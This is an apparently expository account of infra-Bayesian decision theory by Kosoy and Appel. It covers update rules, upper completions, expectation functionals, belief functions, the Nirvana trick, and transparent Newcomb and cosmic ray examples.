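In the coin game, changing the payoffs on tails can change the right answer on heads. Suppose again that the agent says "tails" on tails. If REVERSE HEADS paid 1 on tails instead of 0.5, both off-history values would be 0.5, and "heads" and "tails" would each guarantee 0.5. If COPY paid nothing on tails, the off-history values would be 0 and 0.25, and the agent should say "heads". In both cases, the agent knows that the coin has landed heads and that it will never receive the payoff that changed.

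Setting g to 0 gives an update that depends on neither goals nor plans. Kosoy and Appel noted that this choice gives the closest parallel with ordinary probability theory. But it means not caring about the branches outside Z, and in the coin game it brings back the tie between "heads" and "tails". Economists who study maximin had already encountered the same conflict and devised related rules.

A commenter who worked through the theory asked what fact about reality could make a particular set of a-measures the right one. A convex set of distributions is correct if it contains the true distribution, but it is harder to see what would make the weights and constants correct. Kosoy answered that a convex set guarantees the agent a certain expected utility if the true distribution belongs to it and nothing otherwise, whereas a more general set guarantees different amounts for different true distributions.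 This gives the set a meaning for an agent that is making decisions, but it does not make the set a description of the world that an agent with other goals could use.

### Whether an agent should keep to its plan

The commenter who changed the payoff in REVERSE HEADS suggested that an agent that sees heads should perhaps say "heads" and ignore its former self, since saying "heads" guarantees it 0.1 and saying "tails" guarantees only 0. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule. A prior is subjective, so nothing obliges the later agent to respect it, but one can still ask how the agent would behave if its earlier self could enforce its views.

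Another, more practical reason was that the guarantees she wanted to prove measure an agent's performance from the standpoint of its prior, so a learning algorithm meant to achieve them should not abandon that standpoint partway through. This argument is convincing for an agent whose purpose is to achieve the maximin value, because with the commenter's payoffs, switching to "heads" lowers the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.3. It is less convincing to someone who doubts that the guarantee made in advance is what matters.

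Kosoy accepted that an agent may have reason to trust its later self more than its current self, for example when the later self has had time to run computations. The agent's beliefs about the outside world can then change in ways that her rule does not describe. But the rule applies again if the agent treats the results of its computations as observations.

Another commenter doubted that dynamic consistency was worth so much effort. Humans lack it, and the strongest arguments for it involve an exploiter who profits when the agent faces nearly the same situation again. An agent that keeps discovering new situations may seldom be exploited this way. The commenter suggested looking for a weaker condition that limits how much utility an agent can lose through inconsistency. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement that the theory already met, but she expected that concrete algorithms might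 use simpler updates.

An agent that updates may well still have to work out what it would have done in histories it did not see. As adamShimi explains, a consistent update is meant to let the agent compute its decisions one at a time and still follow the best plan made in advance. But the update does not tell the agent how to compute its off-history value. In the coin game, this takes one multiplication for each environment. In a long interaction, the agent would have to add up its earnings over all the histories it might have seen but did not, which would require knowing what it would have done in each.

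The rule also takes the rest of the policy as given, whether or not it is good. Consider an agent that says "heads" whichever way the coin lands, which guarantees 0.25. Switching to "tails" only when the coin lands heads would lower the guarantee to 0, and switching only when it lands tails would leave it at 0.25. The agent therefore has no reason to change either answer alone, although saying "tails" both times would guarantee 0.5. To reach the best policy, it has to compare whole policies at some point.

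Kosoy suspected that in some environments the agent could forget most of this. If the agent can always get from any state of the world to any other, it can recover from any mistake. She guessed that in that case the agent would lose little expected utility by keeping only the current state when it updates.

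## Deciding when two sets are the same belief

Many different sets of measures and constants match in the worst-case value they give each plan. Besides dynamic consistency, Diffractor and Vanessa therefore also required that these "secretly equivalent" sets count as one hypothesis. To meet this requirement, they needed a test for equivalence, a standard form for each group of equivalent sets, and a proof that any two different standard forms give different values to at least one plan.

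### Members that are never the worst case

Suppose the world is a single bit, and the agent's set has two members. One gives a 1 a probability of 0.3 and the other gives it 0.45. A plan pays u₁ if the bit is 1 and u₀ if it is 0, with both payoffs between 0 and 1. Its worst-case value is

min( 0.3u₁ + 0.7u₀ , 0.45u₁ + 0.55u₀ ).

Adding a third member with a probability of 0.4 doesn't change the minimum for any plan. It gives the plan a value of 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₀, which is one third of the first expression plus two thirds of the second, and an average can't be lower than both of the numbers it averages. The same is true for every probability between 0.3 and 0.45, so the set of two distributions and the whole interval express the same belief.

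Adding limit points doesn't change the worst-case value either, because that value is a greatest lower bound. Kosoy and Appel could therefore require every set to be convex and closed without losing any beliefs. They chose to define limits by weak convergence, which compares the expectations of continuous functions. Under this definition, being certain that a quantity is 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999 approaches being certain that it is 1, whereas under total variation these beliefs never get any closer to that limit. Weak convergence suits an agent that can approximate the truth but has no hypothesis that matches it exactly.

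Other redundant members are not averages. The table compares three pairs with the distribution that assigns probability 0.3 to a 1. This distribution has measure (0.3, 0.7) and constant 0.

| Measure on 1 and 0 | Constant | Change in a plan's value |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0.35, 0.75) | 0 | 0.05u₁ + 0.05u₀ |
| (0.3, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.2u₀ |

None of these changes can be negative, so if the set contains the original distribution, adding any of the three pairs leaves every worst-case value unchanged. The last pair replaces a 20% chance of getting u₀ with a guaranteed 0.2, which never makes a plan worse because u₀ is at most 1.

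The last pair also shows why the theory uses negative measures. Getting to it from the original distribution requires adding the measure (0, −0.2) and the constant 0.2. Together these form an sa-measure but not an a-measure, even though the starting and final pairs are both a-measures. Appel gave this reason when a reader asked why the theory uses sa-measures.

### Upper completion and minimal points

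Kosoy and Appel's standard form, the upper completion, contains every sum of a member of the set and an sa-measure. They proved that for a closed convex set, taking these sums adds exactly the redundant pairs.

The proof uses a match between sa-measures and payoffs from 0 to 1, which is easy to check for one bit. Take any linear function of a pair,

c₁m₁ + c₀m₀ + cb,

and suppose it is never negative on an sa-measure. The measure (1, 0) with constant 0 is an sa-measure, so c₁ is at least 0. The measure (−1, 0) with constant 1 is another, so c₁ is at most c. The same holds for c₀. If c is positive, the function is therefore c times the value of a plan that pays c₁/c and c₀/c, both between 0 and 1. If c is 0, the function is 0 everywhere.

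If a pair lies outside the upper completion, a hyperplane separates it from the completion. The completion extends without limit in the direction of every sa-measure, so the linear function that defines the hyperplane can't be negative on any sa-measure. The function is therefore a multiple of some plan's value. The pair gives that plan a lower value than any member of the completion does, so adding the pair would change the belief.

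The upper completion is the largest set that expresses a given belief. To identify the members that matter, Kosoy and Appel defined a minimal point as a member that cannot be obtained by adding an sa-measure to a different member. In the example, the minimal points are the distributions with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.45. Every other member of the completed set is one of these plus an sa-measure, so an agent looking for the worst case can ignore it.

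Two closed convex sets give every plan the same value exactly when they have the same minimal points. The minimal points therefore identify the belief, though they are not the shortest possible description, since 0.3 and 0.45 alone determine every value. Kosoy and Appel thought someone had probably already proved more general versions of these first theorems in convex analysis.

They also required that every minimal point of an infradistribution be an a-measure. If the measure (0.5, −0.2) with constant 0.2 were minimal, raising u₀ would lower the plan's value whenever that measure was the worst case, so the agent would prefer a plan that gave less utility. The requirement limits negative measures to redundant members, so no expectation depends on them. Kosoy told AXRP that completing the set in this way was "just a technical thing".

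### Different values and different choices

Adding 0.3 to every constant in a set raises the value of every plan by 0.3 and leaves their ranking unchanged. Multiplying every measure and constant by two leaves it unchanged too. Normalisation, which the update rule already includes, removes such differences. If E(0) and E(1) are the original values of a plan that always pays 0 and a plan that always pays 1, each pair becomes

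(m, b) → ( m , b − E(0) ) / ( E(1) − E(0) ).

For example, take the measures (0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.5), each with constant 0.3. Then E(0) is 0.3 and E(1) is 0.7, the smaller of 0.7 and 0.9. Subtracting 0.3 from each constant and dividing the measures and constants by 0.4 gives the measures (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 1.25), with no constants. The second measure sums to 1.5. A normalised set allows this as long as every measure's total plus its constant is at least 1 and some pair reaches 1 exactly. The procedure fails only if the set has a single minimal point whose measure is zero, because every plan then has the same value.

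But even after normalisation, two different beliefs can rank all plans the same way. One belief might be that a coin is fair. Another might have two pairs: 1.5 times the fair-coin distribution with constant 0, and 0.5 times that distribution with constant 0.5. If a plan has expected utility t with a fair coin, its value is t under the first belief and min(1.5t, 0.5 + 0.5t) under the second. Both values rise with t, so an agent with only one hypothesis would make the same choices whichever of these beliefs it held.

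The difference matters once the agent has a prior. Suppose it gives equal weight to its belief about the coin and to some other hypothesis. Plan A has expected utility 0.2 with a fair coin and 0.8 under the other hypothesis, while plan B has 0.5 and 0.45. With the first belief about the coin, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.475, so the agent prefers A. With the second, A is worth 0.55 and B is worth 0.6, so it prefers B. The theorem about minimal points guarantees that different beliefs give some plan different values, but it doesn't guarantee that they lead to different choices unless the agent also considers other hypotheses.

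### A belief as a way of taking expectations

The alternative is to start from the values and leave out the set. In the interview, Kosoy described probability distributions as "gadgets for taking expected values". In classical probability theory, one can define a distribution as a functional, a function that takes another function as its input. This functional takes a payoff function f and returns the expectation of f. It must be linear, give larger functions larger expectations, and return 1 for the function that is 1 everywhere. On a compact space, each such functional corresponds to exactly one probability distribution.

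Kosoy and Appel proved a counterpart for infradistributions. Let X be a compact metric space, and let h assign a number to every continuous function from X to the interval from 0 to 1. Then h is the expectation functional of exactly one infradistribution if it meets these conditions, and every infradistribution has a functional that meets them:

- **Monotone:** if f is at least as large as f′ everywhere, then h(f) ≥ h(f′).
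- **Concave:** h(pf + (1−p)f′) ≥ p·h(f) + (1−p)·h(f′) for every p between 0 and 1.
- **Uniformly continuous:** two functions that are close everywhere have close expectations, with the same standard of closeness for all functions.
- **Normalised:** h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

To get the functional from the set, one takes the lowest value of m(f) + b over all its members. To get the set back, one collects every pair that never gives a lower value than h:

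H = { (m, b) : m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f }.

This correspondence is an instance of Legendre–Fenchel duality, which describes a concave function by the flat surfaces that lie on or above it. A single probability distribution satisfies the same conditions, except that the concavity inequality becomes an equality.

With one bit, a payoff function is a point (u₁, u₀) in a square, and h is a surface above it. For a single probability p of a 1, the surface is a flat sheet with height pu₁ + (1−p)u₀. For the interval from 0.3 to 0.45, two such sheets meet in a ridge along the line u₁ = u₀, because the worst probability is 0.3 where u₁ is larger and 0.45 where u₀ is larger. The heights at two corners of the square, 0.3 and 0.55, are the maximin agent's earlier values for a ticket on a 1 and a ticket on a 0. Midway between these corners the height is 0.5, above their average of 0.425, so concavity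 represents the advantage of hedging.

These heights are enough to recover the interval. A distribution belongs to the set only if its sheet is nowhere below the surface. At the first ticket this requires p ≥ 0.3, and at the second it requires 1 − p ≥ 0.55, which means p ≤ 0.45. If a distribution meets both conditions, its sheet is on or above the surface everywhere else too.

Kosoy and Appel made uniform continuity the general requirement because limits preserve it. A stronger condition, that h changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in f, bounds the weights of the minimal points and makes several proofs easier. But a sequence of functionals that meet this stronger condition can converge to one that doesn't. With only one possible outcome, for instance, a payoff function is a single number t, and h(t) = √t meets all the conditions in the theorem. Its slope grows without bound near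 0, so its minimal points include arbitrarily large weights.

### What the functionals made easier

Many constructions are simpler to define through expectations than through sets. For example, to mix several beliefs in a prior, one averages their expectation functionals, whereas with sets one has to take one member from each, average them, and do this for every possible choice of members.

To turn a belief about a die roll into a belief about whether the roll is even or odd, one treats each payoff on even and odd as a payoff on the roll and evaluates it using the original belief. The result is the same whether one does this before or after mixing beliefs. Proving this with sets would mean checking each condition in turn, but with functionals the proof takes a couple of lines.

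Kosoy told AXRP that she found the functional view more elegant, and that economists use such functionals to describe risk aversion. A reader of the sequence had wondered how far this connection went. Someone who suspects that a bit is slightly more likely to be 1 might bet only a small amount on it out of caution, whereas someone with complete Knightian uncertainty about the bit would not bet at all.

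Kosoy replied that an agent whose belief is a convex set of distributions, and whose utility is linear in money, can always do best by betting either everything or nothing. Suppose the agent has 50 cents and can bet at even odds on whether a bit is 0 or 1. If its interval for the probability of a 1 is 0.3 to 0.45, it bets all 50 cents on 0, which guarantees an expected value of at least 55 cents. If the interval is 0.4 to 0.6, it bets nothing.

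More general infradistributions allow bets in between. In Kosoy's example, one measure puts weight 3 on outcome 0 and the other puts weight 1 on outcome 1, so the value of a plan is min(3u₀, u₁). If the agent bets x dollars on outcome 1, the value is min(3(0.5 − x), 0.5 + x), which is highest at x = 0.25, where both terms equal 0.75. Appel took the duality to show that one can interpret any risk aversion of this kind as uncertainty about the world combined with worst-case reasoning.

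### Three ways to complete a set

Whether a pair is redundant depends on which payoffs the agent might have to evaluate. The theorem about sa-measures assumes payoffs from 0 to 1. If payoffs could be arbitrarily large, a guaranteed 0.2 would no longer make up for losing a 20% chance of a large payoff. If payoffs could be negative, extra measure could lower a plan's value. Each range of payoffs therefore has its own upper completion, and the three pairs compared earlier with the distribution (0.3, 0.7) are not always redundant.

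| What one adds to each member | Payoffs allowed | (0.3, 0.7), constant 0.1 | (0.35, 0.75), constant 0 | (0.3, 0.5), constant 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sa-measure | 0 to 1 | Redundant | Redundant | Redundant |
| Any a-measure | 0 or more | Redundant | Redundant | Matters |
| A constant of at least 0 | Any bounded amount | Redundant | Matters | Matters |

Appel recalled that the two of them changed their minds about three times over which completion to use, because they kept finding results that favoured another one. Adding sa-measures fitted the duality and gave normalisation a clear meaning, since 0 and 1 were the worst and best possible payoffs. It also worked better for a logic of infradistributions they were developing.

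Adding only a-measures would have avoided negative parts. But without a highest payoff, there was no particular reason to fix the value of a guaranteed payoff of 1 at 1 rather than, say, that of a guaranteed payoff of 10 at 10. They had considered another normalisation for this case, but Appel remembered concluding that it failed for beliefs that depend on the agent's policy.

In their next long post on the theory, they switched to adding only constants. Appel had given up after spending a month trying to make the version with payoffs from 0 to 1 work well with several operations, including combining two beliefs by intersecting their sets. The new version can evaluate any bounded quantity, as ordinary probability theory can. It needs no negative measures, and one can find a minimal point by lowering the constant until the pair would leave the set.

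It also resolved a problem with distances. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric matches weak convergence for ordinary measures but not for measures with negative parts, so Kosoy and Appel had already had to remove it from their original definitions.

In exchange, they gave up the clear reason for the normalisation, and an agent with utilities between 0 and 1 doesn't need the extra information about other payoffs. In a later collection of results, Appel again preferred payoffs from 0 to 1, this time using a-measures whose weight and constant add up to at most 1. One can read such a pair as an ordinary probability distribution with two extra outcomes, one that pays 1 and one that pays 0. The constant is the probability of the outcome that pays 1, and any probability left after the weight and the constant goes to the outcome that pays 0.

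The choice of completion does not affect closed convex sets of ordinary distributions. Their minimal points are the same under all three completions, and any two different sets give different values to some payoff between 0 and 1. The indecision over which completion to use concerned only the weights and constants that updating had introduced.

### Ordering beliefs by information

Sets of distributions have a natural order that single distributions lack, in which a subset carries more information than the set that contains it. For a belief about one bit, the full interval of probabilities from 0 to 1 represents complete ignorance, and a single probability is the most informative belief possible. Domain theory, a branch of mathematics used to define what computer programs mean, studies orders of this kind. For example, a program that prints an endless sequence of digits has supplied less information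 after six digits than after seven.

A commenter sketched a proof that Kosoy's fuzzy beliefs form a continuous directed-complete partial order, a standard structure in this field. Directed-complete means that increasingly specific beliefs always have a limit. For instance, the intervals from 0.3 − 1/n to 0.45 + 1/n shrink to the interval from 0.3 to 0.45 as n grows.

Continuous means that one can build each belief from approximations that any such sequence eventually improves on. The interval from 0.2 to 0.5 is one such approximation, since the shrinking intervals eventually fit inside it, but the interval from 0.3 to 0.5 is not, because every interval in the sequence extends below 0.3. The commenter was fairly sure of the result but had given only proof sketches.

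Appel later extended the theory to the data types of Haskell, a programming language, to represent uncertainty about computations. These types are very different from the spaces in the original theorem. Appel worked with functionals because they were the easiest form to generalise. The original proof that functionals correspond to sets did not work for these types, and Appel only later found one that did.

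Researchers in imprecise probability have since developed the connection for sets of ordinary distributions, which they call credal sets. In *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (2026), Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian combine such sets with incomplete descriptions of events and derive rules for conditional probability and Bayesian updating that cover both.

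## From sets of environments to functions of the policy

Since late 2019 Kosoy had used convex sets of environments as an agent's hypotheses. In August 2020 she and Appel replaced these sets with a function that takes a policy and returns a belief about the resulting history.

### An environment that makes no difference

Kosoy and Appel replaced sets of environments with functions of the policy because the sets contain redundant information. In their example, an agent takes action 0 or 1, and the outcome is also 0 or 1. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether it is in ALWAYS 0, where the outcome is 0 whatever it does, or ALWAYS 1, where the outcome is 1 whatever it does. A third environment, MATCH, can be added, where the outcome equals the action. MATCH behaves exactly like ALWAYS 0 if the agent takes action 0 and exactly like ALWAYS 1 if it takes action 1, so adding it gives Murphy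 no new option. Kosoy and Appel called MATCH a chameleon environment.

Kosoy's 2019 space of environments does not remove this redundancy, because it merges two environments only if they behave alike under every policy. MATCH differs from ALWAYS 0 under action 1 and from ALWAYS 1 under action 0, so it is merged with neither. It is redundant only because the set contains both ALWAYS 0 and ALWAYS 1.

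In the square of environments with two actions and two outcomes, ALWAYS 0 and ALWAYS 1 are opposite corners, and their mixtures form the diagonal between them. For either action, the diagonal already contains environments that give each outcome every probability from 0 to 1. Adding the rest of the square therefore doesn't change the worst case for either action.

This depends on the decision to use only deterministic policies. Suppose the agent earns 1 if the outcome differs from its action, and chooses its action with a fair coin that Murphy can't foresee. It earns 0.5 on average in ALWAYS 0, ALWAYS 1 and all their mixtures, but nothing in MATCH, so adding MATCH lowers its guarantee from 0.5 to 0. A deterministic agent can guarantee only 0 with or without MATCH. Kosoy and Appel had already ruled out such coins because of the Nirvana trick.

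### Beliefs that depend on the policy

In *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (August 2020), a belief function assigns each policy a set of a-measures over the histories the policy can produce. Dempster–Shafer theory, an older theory of evidence, uses the same name for a different object. In the example with two outcomes, the belief function assigns each action the set of all distributions over the outcomes. Adding MATCH does not change this, so the redundancy disappears.

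The definition also covers partial policies, which leave the agent's actions open in some situations. One can picture a policy as a tree of actions and observations, and a partial policy as a tree with some branches cut short. Kosoy and Appel proved that the beliefs for complete policies determine the beliefs for all partial policies if the belief function meets certain conditions.

Most of the nine conditions carried over the requirements on infradistributions, such as closure and convexity. One of the others required that Murphy always have an option that avoids Nirvana, since otherwise the agent would ignore everything else and pursue an infinite reward it would never get.

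A continuity condition limited how much the distant future can influence the present. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. The condition allows Omega to fill the box if it predicts that the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, because a change in the agent's plan for round one million then affects nothing until shortly before that round. It rules out an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will take one box forever, because then a change in the plan for any round, however late, would affect the first round. Kosoy and Appel needed this condition to prove that a best policy exists.

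### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal

A belief function is causal if it comes from a set of environments, each with a weight and a constant. One can then recover a set of environments from the function. This set is as large as possible, so it includes every chameleon. In the example with two outcomes, it includes the whole square.

A belief function is pseudocausal if what happens never depends on what the agent would do in a situation of probability zero. More exactly, suppose a distribution over histories is possible under one policy, and another policy would take the same actions in every history to which the distribution gives positive probability. Then the distribution must also be possible under the other policy. An acausal belief function doesn't have to meet this requirement, so it can represent an environment that responds to any feature of the policy, within the limits of the nine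 conditions.

The ordinary Newcomb's problem is pseudocausal because an agent that takes one box ends up in a history where the box is full and it takes one, and no agent that takes both boxes could produce this history. Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal because Omega asks for the payment half the time, so agents that pay and agents that refuse always have different distributions over histories. XOR blackmail is also pseudocausal.

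Kosoy and Appel proved that adding Nirvana in the right places turns any pseudocausal belief function into a causal one, and that deleting every a-measure that gives Nirvana positive probability brings back the original. So for pseudocausal problems, one can work with the belief function to avoid imaginary rewards, or add Nirvana to get a set of environments.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

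Suppose the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. One box always contains $1. Omega puts $100 in the other if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if the agent saw it was full. The best policy is to take only that box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, which earns $100.

The Nirvana trick fails here if Omega never errs. Murphy can guess that the agent would take both boxes if it saw a full one. The box is then empty, so the agent can never prove the guess false. If its policy is to take both boxes when one is empty, it gets $1.

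The result is different if Omega fills the box when it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it *empty*. Suppose the agent would, but Murphy guesses that it wouldn't. The box is then empty and the agent takes only that box, which proves the guess false. The table compares the two versions.

| If full / if empty | Omega considers the full box: true guess | Omega considers the full box: worst guess | Omega considers the empty box: true guess | Omega considers the empty box: worst guess |
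|---|---|---|---|---|
| One / one | $100 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| One / both | $100 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Both / one | $0 | $0 | $101 | $101 |
| Both / both | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |

When Omega considers the full box, the best policy and always taking both boxes each guarantee $1, so maximin ranks them equally. When Omega considers the empty box, maximin selects the best policy, which earns $101 by taking both boxes on seeing a full box and only one on seeing an empty box.

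*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* explains the difference with a general rule. A perfect predictor causes no trouble when the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it. An agent that would leave the $1 behind if it saw an empty box never sees one, and if a false guess puts it in that situation anyway, it can expose the error. The predictor causes trouble when the agent has to give up something in a good situation to make that situation possible, because a false guess then keeps the agent out of the only situation where it could expose the error.

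Strictly speaking, the version with the empty box also breaks the pseudocausal requirement. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing an empty one never finds that box full. If Murphy could guess wrongly, the agent might find $100, and nothing would expose the error. But Murphy has no reason to guess wrongly, because the agent gets only $1 when the guess is correct.

### Two repairs

One fix is to assume that Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake. If this happens 1% of the time, an agent that would take only the full box has a 1% chance of disproving a false guess. Because disproving a guess earns an infinite reward, any such chance is enough to make Murphy guess correctly.

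If the reward is finite, the repair needs a larger one as Omega becomes more accurate. At an error rate of 1%, the best policy earns 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1 = $99.01 if Murphy guesses correctly. If Murphy guesses that the agent would always take both boxes, the policy earns 0.99 × $1 plus 1% of the reward. The correct guess is therefore the worst case only if the reward is at least $9,802. At an error rate of 0.01%, the reward must be almost $990,000. Any reward above $101 leads to the right choice at an error rate of 1%, but one below $9,802 makes the guaranteed value too low, as in counterfactual mugging.

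The agent can also supply the noise itself. Suppose a coin occasionally makes it do the opposite of what it intends. Omega can foresee the coin flip, so it reverses its own decision about the box whenever the coin will reverse the agent's intention. If Murphy guesses that the agent intends to take both boxes, Omega usually leaves the box empty but fills it when the coin will reverse the intention. The agent then sees a full box and intends to take only that box, which proves the guess false even though the coin makes it take both.

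Another repair keeps Omega perfect and uses infinitesimal probabilities. Suppose Omega's error rate is above 0 and at most 1%. If Murphy makes the false guess, the agent's expected value is infinite at every such rate, but drops to $1 at a rate of exactly 0. Kosoy and Appel therefore defined a surmeasure, which labels each history that ends in Nirvana as possible or impossible, and can label a history possible even if its probability is zero. Murphy avoids any option where Nirvana is possible, and so still avoids the false guess in the limit where the error rate is 0.

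With surmeasures, one can turn any acausal belief function into a set of generalised environments. Kosoy and Appel also proved that if an agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of several policy-dependent environments it is in, it chooses the same policies using its belief function as it would by applying maximin directly to those environments. If there is only one such environment, the agent does exactly what UDT recommends. But they called this kind of analysis "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis.

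In 2023, Kosoy leaned toward the view that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed when a perfect Omega considers the full box. To succeed, an agent has to follow the best policy even after an observation that its hypothesis rules out, but a learning agent has to discard a hypothesis after such an observation. She thought there was probably an impossibility theorem here, though she didn't have one.

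This argument counts against the infinitesimal repair, because an event with infinitesimal probability will not occur in any number of rounds. An Omega with a real error rate avoids the problem in principle, but if it errs once in 10,000 rounds, the agent will rarely see the situation that exposes a false guess.

Kosoy proposed that a decision problem should count as fair only if it is pseudocausal. She soon corrected herself about infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension of the framework. Under physicalism, an agent that repeatedly faced this problem would take one box, though it would still differ from UDT in more complicated cases.

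### The restatement of 2021

Appel came to regard *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* as "a somewhat embarrassing post", full of technical conditions and hacks, because they had written it up as soon as they could instead of waiting for the theory to become elegant. Many of the hacks came from treating Nirvana as a special event with infinite reward. For instance, no measure could give Nirvana a negative amount, because the agent's expected reward would then be minus infinity. To combine causal hypotheses in a prior, one had to remove Nirvana, mix the hypotheses and put Nirvana back. To update, one had to discard every a-measure that allowed Nirvana in a branch the observation ruled out, because Nirvana's infinite value would otherwise have ended up in the a-measure's constant term.

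In *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs* (April 2021), Appel reduced the nine conditions to five, defined belief functions only for complete policies, and replaced sets of a-measures with expectation functionals in most of the proofs. Appel also compared four answers to the more general question of what kind of object a hypothesis should be.

| | Static: whole histories | Dynamic: one step at a time |
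|---|---|---|
| Third person: no input for the agent's choice | A belief about the history of the universe | A belief about the initial state, and a rule from each state to the next |
| First person: the agent's choice is an input | A function from the agent's policy to a belief about its history | A belief about the initial state, and a rule from each state and action to the next state and observation |

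A belief function is the static first-person form. The dynamic first-person form generalises the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, by allowing infradistributions in place of probabilities.

Appel worked out how to convert each form into its neighbours. Applying the rule repeatedly converts the dynamic form into the static one. To go from third person to first person, the agent updates on its own choice. The reverse conversion assumes complete Knightian uncertainty about the choice and combines this with what would follow from each possible choice.

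### How the reward appears

Newcomb's problem shows what happens when an agent updates on its own choice. Dividing all payoffs by $2,000,000 makes $1,000,000 worth 0.5 and $1,000 worth 0.0005. A third-person hypothesis about an accurate Omega allows two histories. Either the first box is full and the agent takes only that box, or it is empty and the agent takes both. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which history is real. The hypothesis includes no reward for proving Omega wrong.

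The agent works out what would follow from taking one box by updating on the fact that it takes one box. When the agent updates on an observation, the function g, which assigns values to the outcomes ruled out, has to be the agent's actual utility so that the agent keeps to its plan. But once the agent has settled on an action, it no longer cares what would have happened had it acted differently. Appel therefore looked for a constant value of g and compared 0 with 1, the lowest and highest possible utilities.

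Suppose one distribution in a set gives the action a probability of 0.2, another gives it 0.8, and the agent's expected utility after the action is 0.5 under both. If g is 0, the distributions are worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so Murphy picks the one under which the action was unlikely. If g is 1, they are worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9 and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, so Murphy picks the one under which the action was likely. Appel considered the second result clearly preferable, because a distribution that gave the action a high probability is a better guide to its consequences.

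With g equal to 1, updating on each choice in Newcomb's problem gives these values:

| History in the hypothesis | Agent updates on taking one box | Agent updates on taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Full, and the agent takes one | 0.5 | 1 |
| Empty, and the agent takes both | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Worst case | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

The agent takes one box. Each 1 in the table belongs to a history in which the agent's action differs from the one it has chosen. The 1 is worth $2,000,000 on this scale and has the same effect as the reward Kosoy had previously added by hand for a false guess.

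The same thing happens one step at a time in the dynamic form. Appel called a complete sequence of actions and observations a destiny, and made the agent's destiny the hidden state of the world. If the agent takes the action its destiny specifies, it receives the next observation and the destiny advances by one step. If it takes any other action, updating on that action leaves a contradiction, which has the highest possible utility. The agent's decisions matter because they make bad destinies inconsistent. Turning the contradiction into an ordinary state with maximum utility produces a causal hypothesis with Nirvana in it, and Appel proved that this doesn't change the value of any policy.

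### The worst case over an empty set

Combining beliefs also shows why a contradiction should have the highest utility. To combine two beliefs, we intersect their sets, which leaves Murphy fewer options and so can only raise the worst-case value. If the beliefs contradict each other, Murphy may have no options left, in which case the worst-case value is as high as it can be.

In the version of the theory that allows any bounded payoff, the intersection of all beliefs is the empty set. The worst-case value is the greatest number no larger than the value of any option. The empty set contains no options, so every number satisfies this bound and the worst-case value is infinite.

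In the version with payoffs from 0 to 1, the intersection is not empty. The completed set for every belief contains the pair with zero measure and a constant of 1, because this pair guarantees a payoff of 1 and no plan can give the agent more. The pair is therefore in the intersection of all beliefs and gives the contradiction a value of 1.

Appel proved that updating with g equal to 1 is the same as keeping every outcome that fits the new information and replacing every other outcome with this contradiction. The corresponding update in the other version uses an infinite g. The 2020 post had combined infinite reward with payoffs from 0 to 1, which Appel identified as the main reason the post had become so complicated.

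In a later comment on Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction, Appel wrote that the Nirvana trick had gone from a weird hack to something that "pops straight out when you make all the math as elegant as possible".

### What still depends on the hypothesis

The three kinds of belief function now correspond to three kinds of hidden state. For a causal belief function, the state is a deterministic environment, which has a response to every action. For a pseudocausal one, it is a destiny, and for an acausal one, it is a destiny together with the agent's policy.

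This explains the result for transparent boxes. Suppose Omega considers the full box, and the agent updates on the policy of taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty. If the state is only a destiny, two destinies fit this policy. In one, the agent finds $100. In the other, it finds an empty box and leaves with $1, so the worst case is $1. If the state also includes the policy, only the destiny with $100 remains. The derivation therefore produces the reward but does not remove the failure.

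Appel also proved that if the policy affects the world only through the actions it produces, any sufficiently well-behaved first-person dynamic hypothesis gives a pseudocausal belief function, apart from normalisation. To get an acausal belief function, the agent must also update the initial state on its policy. This supports Kosoy's choice of pseudocausality as the test of a fair problem, because pseudocausality covers every case in which the agent influences the world by acting in it.

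The finite reward has limits even within this class of problems. In one of Appel's examples, the Egyptian god Anubis decides whether an agent may enter the afterlife, based entirely on what the agent would do there in a very unlikely situation. If Anubis guesses wrongly, the agent is probably lost, and it has only a tiny chance of proving the guess false. Appel introduced a weaker condition under which a false guess never lowers the agent's guarantee, as long as its ordinary utilities stay below some number x. For transparent boxes with an error rate of 1%, x must be about 0.01, so Nirvana must be worth about a hundred times as much as the best ordinary outcome.

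Another difficulty is that updating on an action rewards the agent for doing something unlikely under its hypothesis. The cosmic ray problem shows this. An agent gets 0.4 for going left and 0.5 for going right, but a cosmic ray may flip its decision and damage it, in which case it gets 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, and believes that it would go right only if a ray struck. An agent that follows evidential decision theory goes left because going right would be evidence of damage, and so it confirms its prediction.

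Appel compared three hypotheses for an infra-Bayesian agent.

| Hypothesis | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution: 99.9% left without a ray, 0.1% right because of a ray | 0.4006 | 0.999 |
| Two distributions: certainly left without a ray, or certainly right because of a ray | 0.4 | 0 |
| Two distributions: a 99.9% chance of going left or of going right without a ray, and a 0.1% chance that a ray reverses the direction | 0.4006 | 0.5005 |

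With a single distribution, the agent goes right, but only because it had expected not to. The same reasoning could lead it to launch nuclear weapons because it was nearly certain it wouldn't. The other two hypotheses give sensible results. The agent goes left if going right causes the rays, and goes right if rays are rare whatever it does.

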